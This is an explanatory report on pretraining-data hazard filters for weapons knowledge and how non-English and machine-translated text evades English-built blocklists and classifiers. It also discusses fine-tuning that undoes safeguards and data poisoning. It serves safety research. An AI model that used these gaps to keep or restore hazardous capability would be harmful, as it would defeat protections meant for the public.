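# Non-English text and hazard filters for AI training data

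## How hazard filters work, and why language is a problem for them

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text, mostly web pages, on which it is trained to predict the next word. Some of those pages contain information that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Some developers therefore run a hazard filter before training, which looks for weapons-relevant documents in the corpus and removes them. The best-documented tests of hazard filters used English text and filters built for English, but developers draw their corpora from the web, which contains many languages. How much this matters depends on how much hazardous text in other languages these filters miss, and on how much of what a model learns from that text it can use in English.

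Filtering data before training appeals to developers because safeguards added to a finished model have proved fragile. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and unlearning, which changes the model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, point out that unlearning methods often leave some of the harmful content in place or damage other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of texts) consistently undo existing safeguards. If the harmful material was never in the training data, fine-tuning should have no knowledge of it to restore.

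### Blocklists, classifiers and their errors

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words or names whose presence flags a document. It takes little compute, because the computer only has to look for matching strings of characters, but it can flag harmless documents that contain a listed word. A hazard classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a document is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones.

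Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are actually hazardous.

Suppose a developer wants to remove everything about beekeeping from a corpus of one million documents. The corpus holds 1,000 documents on the subject, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. The filter flags 1,784 documents: 882 of the English beekeeping pages, 10 of the non-English ones, and 892 pages on other subjects, such as spelling bees and honey cake. Precision is 892 out of 1,784, or 50%. Recall is 892 out of 1,000, or 89.2%. But a tester who had labelled only English pages would report a recall of 882 out of 900, or 98%, which is correct for English. The filter missed 108 beekeeping pages, and 90 of them are in languages the tester never looked at.

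### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

The most detailed public account of a hazard filter comes from O'Brien's group, whose members work at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filter targets biology, and they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) both to build it and to test the result. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, about proxy knowledge, meaning facts closely related to weapons knowledge but not dangerous themselves. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. The questions come with two collections of scientific papers. The forget set has 24,453 papers on the proxy topics, which a model should not know, and the retain set has 66,360 papers on general biology, which it should still know.

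O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from the forget set. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, read the papers and pull out technical terms that would rarely occur in ordinary writing. A second round of prompts asked whether each term, taken alone, had to do with biological risk. The researchers then dropped terms that were about as common in general biology, keeping those for which forget-set papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. This left 6,178 terms. (Their main description has all 24,453 papers supplying terms; their technical appendix has 15,231, the portion they set aside for training.)

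In the full two-stage design, a document with fewer than two blocklist terms goes straight into the training data, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. A document with two or more terms goes to a classifier, which the group made by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small model for reading and sorting text, on 198,184 documents. If trained only on scientific papers, the classifier would have learned to recognise only scientific papers, so they added versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with ordinary web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

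They set the threshold very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through. At that setting, the two stages together removed 4.96% of the documents in the last phase of training, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

The filter that the group calls "strong" has no classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklist terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 34.5 million out of 410 million. The "weak" filter uses the same blocklist for pretraining and adds the classifier only for annealing, a final phase of training on higher-quality text. Both of the main filtered models were therefore trained on 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) filtered by string matching alone, followed by 50 billion more in annealing. This matters for non-English text because a list of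 strings is about as tied to one language as a filter can be.

The blocklist had a recall of 98% on labelled test documents. Its precision was 58% on the WMDP collections and the texts derived from them, and 44% when the test set also included the web pages labelled by Llama. Many false alarms were news stories about the economic effects of COVID-19. The researchers did not measure recall or precision on the training corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from what happened to the models that recall was high.

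They trained those models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 550 billion tokens of training data, so that only the filtering differed. They also changed the test, because a model could score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions by always choosing the longest answer, without knowing any biology. They removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868 "robust" ones. In a second version, the cloze test, the researchers don't show the model the four options together but check which one it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Guessing scores 25% on either version. MMLU, in the last column, is a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects.

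| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score at or near chance on the cloze test. They score nine or ten points above chance on the robust questions, perhaps because some tricks for answering multiple-choice questions still work after the questions were repaired. General knowledge drops slightly with the strong filter and hardly at all with the weak one.

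The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the forget set for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, the group's plain-language account of the work, reports that every model's score rose, but the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one. The group therefore claims that filtering resists tampering, but not that it would hold against an unlimited supply of good data. For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous material. Its protection disappeared after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was also enough to break it, but had no effect on the filtered models.

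Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt, a limit unrelated to language. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. The filter had removed only stored knowledge, so the case for filtering depends on how completely it keeps that knowledge out of the training data.

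### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own test in the same month, August 2025. Chen and colleagues took on a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and put more of their effort into choosing a classifier. They count six methods, which fall into five families:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
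- a large model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) prompted with written rules about what to flag, in two versions
- a comparison of two models, one of them specialised on harmful text, which flags a document that the specialised model finds much easier to predict
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words
- a list of hazardous names, with each document scored by how densely they occur in it

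The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to WMDP questions served as the harmful documents, and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as the harmless ones. They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They did not score the list of names, which they had designed to catch only some of the harm. The prompted large model scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model at 0.94. Running the large model over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the small one to scan it. Adding the large model as a second check did not help in actual training.

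The team then pretrained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). They describe this as a 33% reduction, which refers to accuracy above chance. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, science, prose, code and mathematics showed no significant drop.

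The effect is real but modest, perhaps partly because the unfiltered model had little of the knowledge to begin with. The same calculation for the robust questions in *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of about half for the weak filter and 42% for the strong one, though the models and questions differ too much for a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

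### Which languages the experiments covered

The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on DCLM, a corpus that Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the text, removed junk and duplicates, and kept the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest. Their paper, *DataComp-LM*, lists multilinguality as one way others might expand the work. O'Brien and colleagues call DCLM "an English-language web corpus".

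A corpus like that leaves out a great deal of text, usually through language identification, which automatically determines each document's language. The builders of FineWeb, an English corpus, kept documents that scored at least 0.65 for English. About 40% of Common Crawl documents passed, and *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor, starts from the other 60%. The English share depends on at what stage of processing it is measured. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, reports 58.2% among documents that had already gone through some cleaning. By either measure, choosing English removes several times as many documents as the strong filter, which removes 8.42%.

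This choice also acts as a crude hazard filter, because it removes nearly all foreign-language text, including text on weapons. A developer who wants a model that works in many languages gives up that protection. The hazard filter itself then has to catch foreign-language text on weapons, which it never had to do in *Deep Ignorance*.

The filter's classifier was also trained mostly on English text. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes training its base model, ModernBERT, on two trillion tokens of "primarily English data". O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on English text only. The annealing data included Flan, a collection of exercises that teach a model to follow instructions, many of which are translations. One Flan document that the weak filter removed was a set of sentences to translate into French, including a harmless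 one about drought monitoring. The researchers suggest that translation exercises may be a common cause of false alarms in Flan. They sampled only removed documents, however, so they could not have found hazardous French passages that the classifier let through.

O'Brien and colleagues reproduce WMDP questions only in English and do not report testing their models on any in another language. Chen and colleagues do not specify the language of their corpus, classifier or questions. Anthropic's corpus may well have contained other languages, but the company has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether it did or how well its classifier handled them.

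These results therefore cannot show what share of hazardous documents in Russian, Hindi or Portuguese either filter would catch. The blocklist's 98% recall is for English documents. The results also cannot show that a model trained on a filtered multilingual corpus would end up with as little hazardous knowledge as the *Deep Ignorance* models, which were trained on hardly any non-English text, hazardous or harmless. A model that scores low on English questions might also do better on the same questions in another language.

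There are good reasons to doubt that the English figures carry over to other languages. A blocklist containing "beekeeper" will not match the German word *Imker*, and a term in Greek or Arabic script shares no characters with its English equivalent. The two-stage design makes this worse. Only documents that trip the blocklist reach the classifier, so replacing ModernBERT with a classifier that handles a hundred languages would change little while the blocklist stayed English. Most German pages on beekeeping would still pass the first stage unflagged. The size of these losses has to be measured, and technical vocabulary that many languages share may make them smaller than the beekeeping example suggests.

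### Two separate problems

Language can defeat a hazard filter in two ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

One problem is that the filter can fail to recognize a hazardous document because of its language or script, so the document stays in the corpus. Because this is a property of the filter, anyone with labelled documents in that language can measure it, as recall, without training a language model.

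The other problem arises inside the model, through cross-lingual knowledge transfer, which is a model's ability to answer in one language with a fact it learned in another. A model that has read about beekeeping only in German may or may not be able to answer a question about it in English. To measure transfer, researchers need a trained model and reliable knowledge of what was in its training data, so that they can ask in English about facts that appeared only in German. This is slower and more expensive than testing a classifier, but classifier scores cannot replace it.

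How much hazardous text a filter misses and how well the model transfers knowledge between languages can vary independently. A filter might miss nearly every German page on a hazardous subject, but if the model is poor at using those pages in English, an English test would show little harm. The model would still have learned what the filter missed, though, and a German speaker could ask for it in German. Or the filter might miss only a few pages and the model might be able to use everything in them in English. The harm would then depend on how much missed text it takes to restore a capability. If the filter caught everything in every language, there would be no hazardous knowledge to transfer.

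## Three views of how much the language gap matters

Researchers who build hazard filters have written very little about languages. O'Brien and colleagues list the "massively multilingual nature of internet text" among the reasons why web-scale data is hard to clean, but they ran no experiment on it. Most of the argument has been about labelling errors in general: how many hazardous documents a filter can miss before it stops being useful, and what should make up for the misses. These arguments bear on the language gap because a filter that works badly on German mislabels German documents. Applying them this way is an inference, though, and it works better for some arguments than for others.

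One view is that the language gap is serious. A second is that developers can live with it or fix it. A third is that no filter will ever cover every language, so other methods are also needed. Researchers don't divide into rival camps over these views, and some give arguments for more than one.

### The gap is serious

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of hazardous text wrongly labelled as harmless could give a model a dangerous capability. They also cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents the attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, larger models need more accurate filters to stay equally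 safe.

The beekeeping example shows what this would mean for languages. Suppose 100 missed pages are enough to teach any model the subject. If the corpus has 1,000 beekeeping pages, the filter needs a recall of 90%. If the corpus is ten times the size and has 10,000, the filter needs 99%. Now suppose, as before, that a tenth of the pages are not in English and that the filter catches only a tenth of those. In the larger corpus it misses 900 non-English pages, so even if it catches every English page, its recall cannot exceed 91%, which is short of the 99% it needs.

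Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned basic French from short French passages scattered through English documents. French is a language skill rather than technical knowledge, but GPT-2 learned it from text that made up very little of the corpus.

There is also some reason to think that hazardous text exists in other languages and that English filters would miss it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from an industry body, notes that non-English literature contains relevant technical knowledge, though the brief covers testing finished models, not training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a classifier for harmful prompts missed them much more often in translation when it was trained only on English.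 Its developers attribute this to a lack of harmful training examples in the other languages. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier also lacked such examples.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference from poisoning to ordinary text that a filter misses. Attackers write planted documents to produce a particular effect, whereas a stray German page wasn't written to teach a language model anything. A model also probably needs many facts from many pages to become competent in a technical subject. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters, but they did not measure this.

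### The gap is tolerable or repairable

O'Brien and colleagues expect that improving their filters is "a tractable engineering problem" and that filtering has no built-in limit here. They were writing about filters that remove too much harmless text, so applying the claim to languages goes beyond what they said. It is still a natural extension, because they had already widened their classifier's training data beyond scientific papers, and adding translations is the same kind of fix.

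Training a classifier on translated examples requires some care. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. The developers fixed this by including both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

Developers have already extended other kinds of filter to many languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) combines machine translation with multilingual embeddings to reuse classifiers that pick out good English text for other languages. These embeddings assign similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever their language. Related projects cover 17, 20 and more than 100 languages. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open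 multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers trained for nine languages.

Results varied by language in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). Multilingual classifiers gave the best results for Spanish and Chinese, but an Arabic classifier trained on an enlarged dataset seemed to do worse than no filtering. Mistakes also matter less in quality filtering than in hazard filtering, because a few badly written pages do a model almost no harm, while a few missed hazardous pages might matter a great deal.

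Rathi and Radford offer a different reassurance, that a filter can work even if its classifier is poor. They agree that labelling errors make filtering much less effective. But a developer can lower the threshold until the classifier catches nearly all the hazardous text, though this also removes a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, because it needs fewer examples. In their experiments, which removed medical knowledge from models trained on English web text, filtering also became more effective as the models grew. This seems to conflict with the idea that larger models need better filters, although they warn that the trend could reverse in models large enough to learn from the few samples the filter misses.

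Lowering a classifier's threshold for another language helps only if the classifier still scores relevant pages higher than other pages in that language. Suppose a beekeeping classifier gives German pages about bees a score of only 0.2 and other German pages 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 for German would separate them. If all German pages score about the same regardless of subject, lowering the threshold removes either none or all of them. Similarly, making a blocklist stricter by requiring one match instead of two doesn't help if a German page contains no listed terms.

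A developer might also tolerate the gap if models are bad at using in English what they learned in another language. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) mixed invented facts into the training data of bilingual models and then asked about them in both languages. In a small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. If hazardous knowledge transfers as poorly, Arabic text that a filter misses would help people who ask in Arabic far more than people who ask in English.

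### Other safeguards must carry part of the load

No developer can get reliable labels in all of the world's thousands of languages. On this view, developers should expect some wrong labels and choose methods that still work despite them.

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking for this purpose. The developer reserves a small part of the model's parameters for hazardous knowledge. Text that the classifier confidently labels hazardous can change only those parameters. For some text labelled harmless, the developer switches the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining text, which includes any hazardous documents the classifier missed, trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what the model stored there. The method tolerates wrong labels because, once the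 reserved parameters have begun to specialise, missed hazardous text also tends to change mostly those parameters. Shilov and colleagues saw this in small models.

They did not test whether missed German text would follow labelled English text into the same parameters. One of their experiments used two languages, but the knowledge to be removed was Spanish itself, and both the labelled and the missed documents were in Spanish. With a language gap, nearly all the labelled hazardous documents are in English and most of the missed ones are not. The results from Gaber and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the missed text would follow the labelled text in that case. If a model stores the Arabic version of a fact separately from the English version, the two may not end up in the same reserved parameters. Poor transfer between languages would then make the gap less harmful for English questions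 but also make this remedy less effective.

Another approach is to train the model against a subject while it learns everything else. *DETER* (2026) combines this suppression with filtering, using medical knowledge as the target in models of up to about a billion parameters. *DETER* suggests that filtering may become more important in larger models, which might have enough capacity to learn the subject despite the suppression. It also notes that documents the classifier misses stay in ordinary training and keep teaching the model the subject. Suppression therefore adds protection but still needs a reasonably good filter.

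The remaining option is to add safeguards after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made up for one weakness of filtering by stopping models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. However, none of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage containing the answer. Rathi and Radford likewise recommend filtering as one safeguard among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles.

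Later safeguards are fragile in open-weight models, and they also have language gaps. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested editing models with English examples to stop them producing toxic text, and for most models the effect largely failed to carry over to other languages. Developers also rarely do safety training outside English, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If a filter misses hazardous text in some language and a model is trained on it, a safeguard that is weak in the same language adds little protection.

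### Five points in dispute

When someone asks questions in English, the first four points below fit into a rough calculation. It multiplies the number of hazardous documents in other languages by the share that the filter misses and by how much one such document is worth compared with an English one, then compares the result with the amount of text needed to teach a model the capability.

The original beekeeping corpus had 100 non-English pages, and the filter missed 90 of them. If each is worth 5.9% of an English page, as in the larger model that Gaber and colleagues trained, the 90 are worth about five English pages. The filter also missed 18 English pages, so the language gap would be the smaller problem for English questions. If each non-English page were worth half an English page, the 90 would be worth 45, and the language gap would be the larger problem. This is only an illustration,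 because Gaber and colleagues measured repeated mentions of single facts, not whole documents on a subject.

1. How much hazardous text exists outside English? A large amount would suggest that the gap is serious, and a very small amount that it is tolerable. The text does not have to be original to matter, because a German translation can put back what the filter removed in English. It also matters how the text is spread. If most of it is in a few widely used languages, developers can build filters for those. If it is spread thinly over hundreds, they will have to depend more on other safeguards.

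2. How much of that text do filters miss? Low recall in the filters that developers actually use would point to a serious gap. If recall then rose close to the English level once developers added examples in other languages, that would favour repair. The case for other safeguards would be strongest if recall stayed low in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language tools, even after such efforts.

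3. How far does the knowledge cross between languages? If models can use in English most of what they learn in other languages, every missed document counts for English-speaking users and the gap is serious. Poor transfer would make the gap more tolerable, though only for English use. It could also weaken safeguards that developers train in English, because these might leave the knowledge untouched in other languages.

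4. How much missed text does it take to restore a capability? If a small, fixed number of documents is enough for a model of any size, the gap is serious and methods that tolerate wrong labels become more attractive. If it takes a large share of the literature on a subject, a filter with mediocre recall outside English may be good enough. The research on poisoning suggests that a small number might do, while Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better in larger models is more reassuring. Neither deals with hazardous text that a filter missed because of its language.

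5. What does it cost to close the gap? O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model, but the blocklist sent it only about one document in twelve. Without an English blocklist in front of it, a multilingual classifier of the same size might cost around ten times as much to run. Developers would also need labels from people who know both the subject and the language, and lower thresholds would remove harmless text from languages that may have little to spare. Low costs would favour repair. High costs would favour other safeguards if the gap turns out to be serious, and leaving it alone if it does not.

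## How much relevant science is published outside English

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, gives a rough idea of how much technical text exists in languages other than English. Its counts include papers whether or not they are dangerous, so they can only suggest the size of the literature in which hazardous text might occur.

### English in the scientific indexes

The English share of science depends heavily on the index used. Web of Science, a commercial database, selects journals partly by how often other papers cite them. OpenAlex, a free database run by a non-profit, accepts a much wider range of scholarly work. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for articles from 2000 to 2020. According to the databases' own language labels, English made up 96.4% of articles in Web of Science and 75% in OpenAlex.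 Scopus, the other large commercial index, is also almost entirely English.

The OpenAlex figure was too high. OpenAlex uses software to infer a paper's language from the abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract, and most papers in other languages also have an English title and abstract. A team of 14 people checked 6,836 sampled articles by hand and established the language of 5,747. From these they estimated that English accounts for 68% of OpenAlex. No other language reaches 5%, but OpenAlex holds about twice as many Chinese articles as its labels indicate, and almost three times as many Russian ones.

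The filter in the beekeeping example caught 98% of English pages and 10% of pages in other languages. Its overall recall would be about 95% if 96.4% of all beekeeping pages were in English, and about 70% if 68% were.

The share of papers in other languages also seems to be growing. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, used a third database, Dimensions, and found that the English share fell from 93.86% in 1990 to 85.51% in 2023, mainly because of growth in Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. Part of the change comes from better indexing of non-English journals. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) puts English at 80–95% of academic publishing, depending on the field, but describes its share as growing. It makes this point briefly and cites two earlier works, whereas Pradier et al. measured the trend themselves.

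### What the indexes leave out

Even 68% is probably too high for science as a whole, because OpenAlex lacks many journals in other languages. The best evidence concerns Chinese. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found 734 of 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals (37%) in OpenAlex. OpenAlex had only 24% of the articles from those journals, and it labelled 92% of the articles it did have as English.

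Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, investigated why China's output in OpenAlex rose to the American level by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016, while Web of Science and Scopus showed steady growth. They found no sign that OpenAlex had placed foreign institutions in China by mistake. They traced the pattern to a single supplier, China's main national database, which had provided 60–70% of the country's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 but almost none by 2016. In a random sample of papers from that database that OpenAlex labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese.

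Dimensions is missing a large amount of non-English literature. Zhang and colleagues cite an official Chinese count of about 997,300 articles in Chinese-language natural science journals in 2023. The Dimensions figures work out to only about 845,000 papers that year in all languages other than English, across all fields. If Dimensions contained none of the Chinese articles, adding them would lower the English share for 2023 from 85.5% to about 73%.

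Journals elsewhere are missing too, because Dimensions and OpenAlex both rely on a registry of digital identifiers that publishers have to pay for. Pradier and her co-authors cite a survey that found 54% of Latin American journals in a large open-access directory had no lasting identifier of any kind.

A raw count of articles may still exaggerate how much advanced research appears only in Chinese. *Anglicization of science in China* finds that, of 2.2 million publications from projects funded by the country's national science foundation, 66.2% were in English and 33.8% in Chinese. By contrast, official statistics for 2023 show more articles in Chinese-language journals than the about 728,700 that Chinese researchers had in a major international index. The two counts cover different papers, but they would be consistent with researchers sending their better-funded work to English-language journals.

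### Languages on the web

English has a much smaller share of the web, the source of most training text, than of the scientific indexes. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages instead of sites and relies partly on estimates, puts English at 20.08% and Chinese at 19.04%.

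Common Crawl lies between these figures, with about 40% of its documents mainly in English. It identifies each document's main language with an automatic detector that recognises 160 languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an analysis of one 2026 crawl, lists 122 languages that each have under 0.1% of the pages. These statistics cover HTML pages, so they leave out PDFs, the format in which journals publish many of their papers.

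The non-English *FineWeb2* corpus has about 5 billion documents and takes up 20 terabytes. It covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but most of the text is in a few languages.

| Language | Documents (millions) | Size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 | 5.82 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 | 2.42 |
| German | 496 | 1.51 |
| Spanish | 441 | 1.32 |
| Japanese | 400 | 1.50 |
| French | 360 | 1.11 |

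These six languages have about 60% of the documents and more than two thirds of the bytes. Russian's lead is much larger in bytes than in documents, partly because a Cyrillic letter normally takes two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one.

If hazardous text were distributed like this, filters for a handful of languages would cover most of it. The smallest collections are numerous but seem less worrying. In 70% of the language-script combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, which are unlikely to contain much specialised weapons knowledge. The language detector may account for some of this pattern. For many languages its training text came mostly from the Bible, so it may fail to recognise other kinds of writing in them.

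### Why these shares are a poor guide to hazardous text

Hazardous documents are a tiny part of science and an even smaller part of the web, and there is no reason to expect their mix of languages to match that of either.

The share of papers in English varies by field. In Dimensions, almost all papers in the natural sciences and engineering are in English. The share is somewhat lower in biology and medicine, and lowest in the social sciences and humanities, where Pradier and her co-authors put it at 91.33% and Research Information's *English dominance in scholarly publishing declines, new languages gain ground* puts it at 89.91%. Both figures are above the overall English share for 2023, so the order of the fields is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. Weapons-relevant knowledge belongs mostly to the natural sciences and medicine, which suggests that less of it is in other languages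 than the overall shares imply.

But this pattern comes from an index that misses much of the national literature. Of the 6.5 million articles in the 734 Chinese journals that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex, 2.1 million are in medicine and health and another 1.5 million are in industrial technology. Literature in a national language can be highly technical even when international indexes contain little of it.

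The share of science published outside English also depends on the age of the text. The studies by Céspedes and Pradier begin in 2000 and 1990, when English already dominated, but earlier science was more evenly divided among languages. Azizi Search's *Languages of science*, an encyclopaedia article, describes English gradually overtaking French and German after the First World War, and Soviet research expanding rapidly after the Second. Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all ran state weapons programmes during the twentieth century, and their scientists worked in different languages. Recent publication figures don't measure how much those scientists wrote. The existence of a programme also doesn't mean that useful text from it is on the web, because states kept most of this work secret.

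English abstracts complicate the count further. A filter that reads a whole document might catch a German paper because of its English abstract. But if the abstract is on its own web page and the German text is in a separate file, the filter could remove the abstract and leave the paper. Some journals also publish English editions, but these aren't always translations. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese geology journal whose English edition is a separate journal with its own articles.

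Much scientific text never reaches a web corpus. A crawler normally collects only what a site shows to visitors who haven't logged in, so it misses papers that a national database reserves for subscribers. Céspedes and colleagues could not find 986 of the articles in their sample, or about one in seven, even though they also searched university repositories and academic search engines. Subscriptions keep out many English papers too, so they could raise or lower the share of other languages in a corpus. A developer who buys access to a national database could collect the papers it reserves for subscribers.

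### New knowledge and repeated knowledge

Some non-English text contains knowledge that no English source has, while some repeats what English sources say, as translations, textbooks and summaries do. If a developer leaves the English text unfiltered, only the first kind adds knowledge to the corpus. Once a filter has removed the English sources, the second kind does too, because it repeats what the filter removed.

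Suppose that 20 of the 100 non-English beekeeping pages describe methods that no English page mentions, and the other 80 repeat familiar advice. In an unfiltered corpus, those 80 add little to the 900 English pages. The filter removes 882 of the English pages but misses 90 of the non-English ones. If it misses non-English pages with new methods and those with familiar advice at the same rate, 18 of the missed pages contain new methods and 72 contain advice that is now scarce in English. Counting only the new methods would overlook four fifths of the missed pages.

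The repeated pages might even matter more, because they cover the basics many times, and a model needs the basics before it can use an unusual method.

Translation created a good deal of this overlap. Access to Russian journals became a major policy issue in the United States after the Second World War and, according to the encyclopaedia article, prompted the early development of machine translation. American publishers and scientific societies also produced complete English editions of many Soviet journals. Much of the openly published Soviet science of that period therefore exists in both languages, and a filter that removes the English version may miss the Russian original. The translation schemes covered mainly published journals, so they are little guide to how much unpublished work has an English version.

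Machine-translated web pages add more copies, and the usual deduplication doesn't remove them. The *FineWeb2* pipeline compares documents only within the same language, by looking for shared sequences of words, so a Spanish translation of a German page would stay in the corpus along with the original.

It is harder to find out how much knowledge is available only in other languages. Citations provide indirect evidence, because a paper that relies on English sources is more likely to repeat or extend work already available in English. Pradier and colleagues found that 98.89% of the references in their data point to English documents, and at least 92% do even in the countries that publish least in English. This suggests that few scientific communities work in isolation from English-language research.

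However, the citation data are weakest for non-English papers, where they are most needed, because databases record those papers' references much less often. Zhang and colleagues found references for only 7% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex. Articles in some languages also often cite work in the same language. More than a quarter of the references in Indonesian articles are to other Indonesian publications, although under 3% of all papers are in Indonesian. A paper that cites only English sources can also report a result that appears nowhere else.

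The Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can do with knowledge available mainly in other languages, but it does not estimate how much of this knowledge there is.

These studies put the share of scientific papers in languages other than English anywhere from under 4% to about a third, depending on the index. None of them counts hazardous documents by language, and the non-English share of hazardous text could fall outside that range. To count hazardous documents in a language, a developer would need specialists who can read it or a classifier known to work in it. Building a filter for that language would require the same resources.

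## Machine-translated copies of documents a filter has removed

Some non-English text on hazardous subjects is machine-translated from English pages. A developer who has removed an English page can use it to search for its translations, even without anyone who reads the other languages, so these copies are easier to deal with than text originally written in those languages.

### How one page ends up in dozens of languages

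Free machine translation has been available online since 1997. A site owner can install a plug-in that offers every page in thirty languages, and if each version has its own address, a crawler collects thirty pages. Some owners do this for their readers and others for advertising revenue. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked up a sample of English sentences that also appeared in at least seven other languages. Most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. The researchers think people wrote these articles in English and translated them in bulk to earn more from advertising.

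A hazard filter evaluates each document separately. When it removes an English page about beekeeping, the Polish version stays in the corpus unless the filter flags it too.

Corpus builders usually look for duplicates by comparing strings. The common method, MinHash, splits each document into short overlapping runs of words. It then estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a cut-off of 0.8, above which two documents count as near duplicates.

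The *FineWeb2* pipeline computes 112 numerical fingerprints per document from runs of five words, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents match if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. Each fingerprint agrees with a probability equal to the Jaccard similarity *s*, so the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. For two nearly identical English pages with a similarity of 0.8, that is 92%. An English page and its Polish translation might share a few names and numbers, giving a similarity of 0.05 at most, and the chance falls to about one in two billion. The pipeline compares documents only within one language, but this makes little difference because comparing them across languages would find almost no matches.

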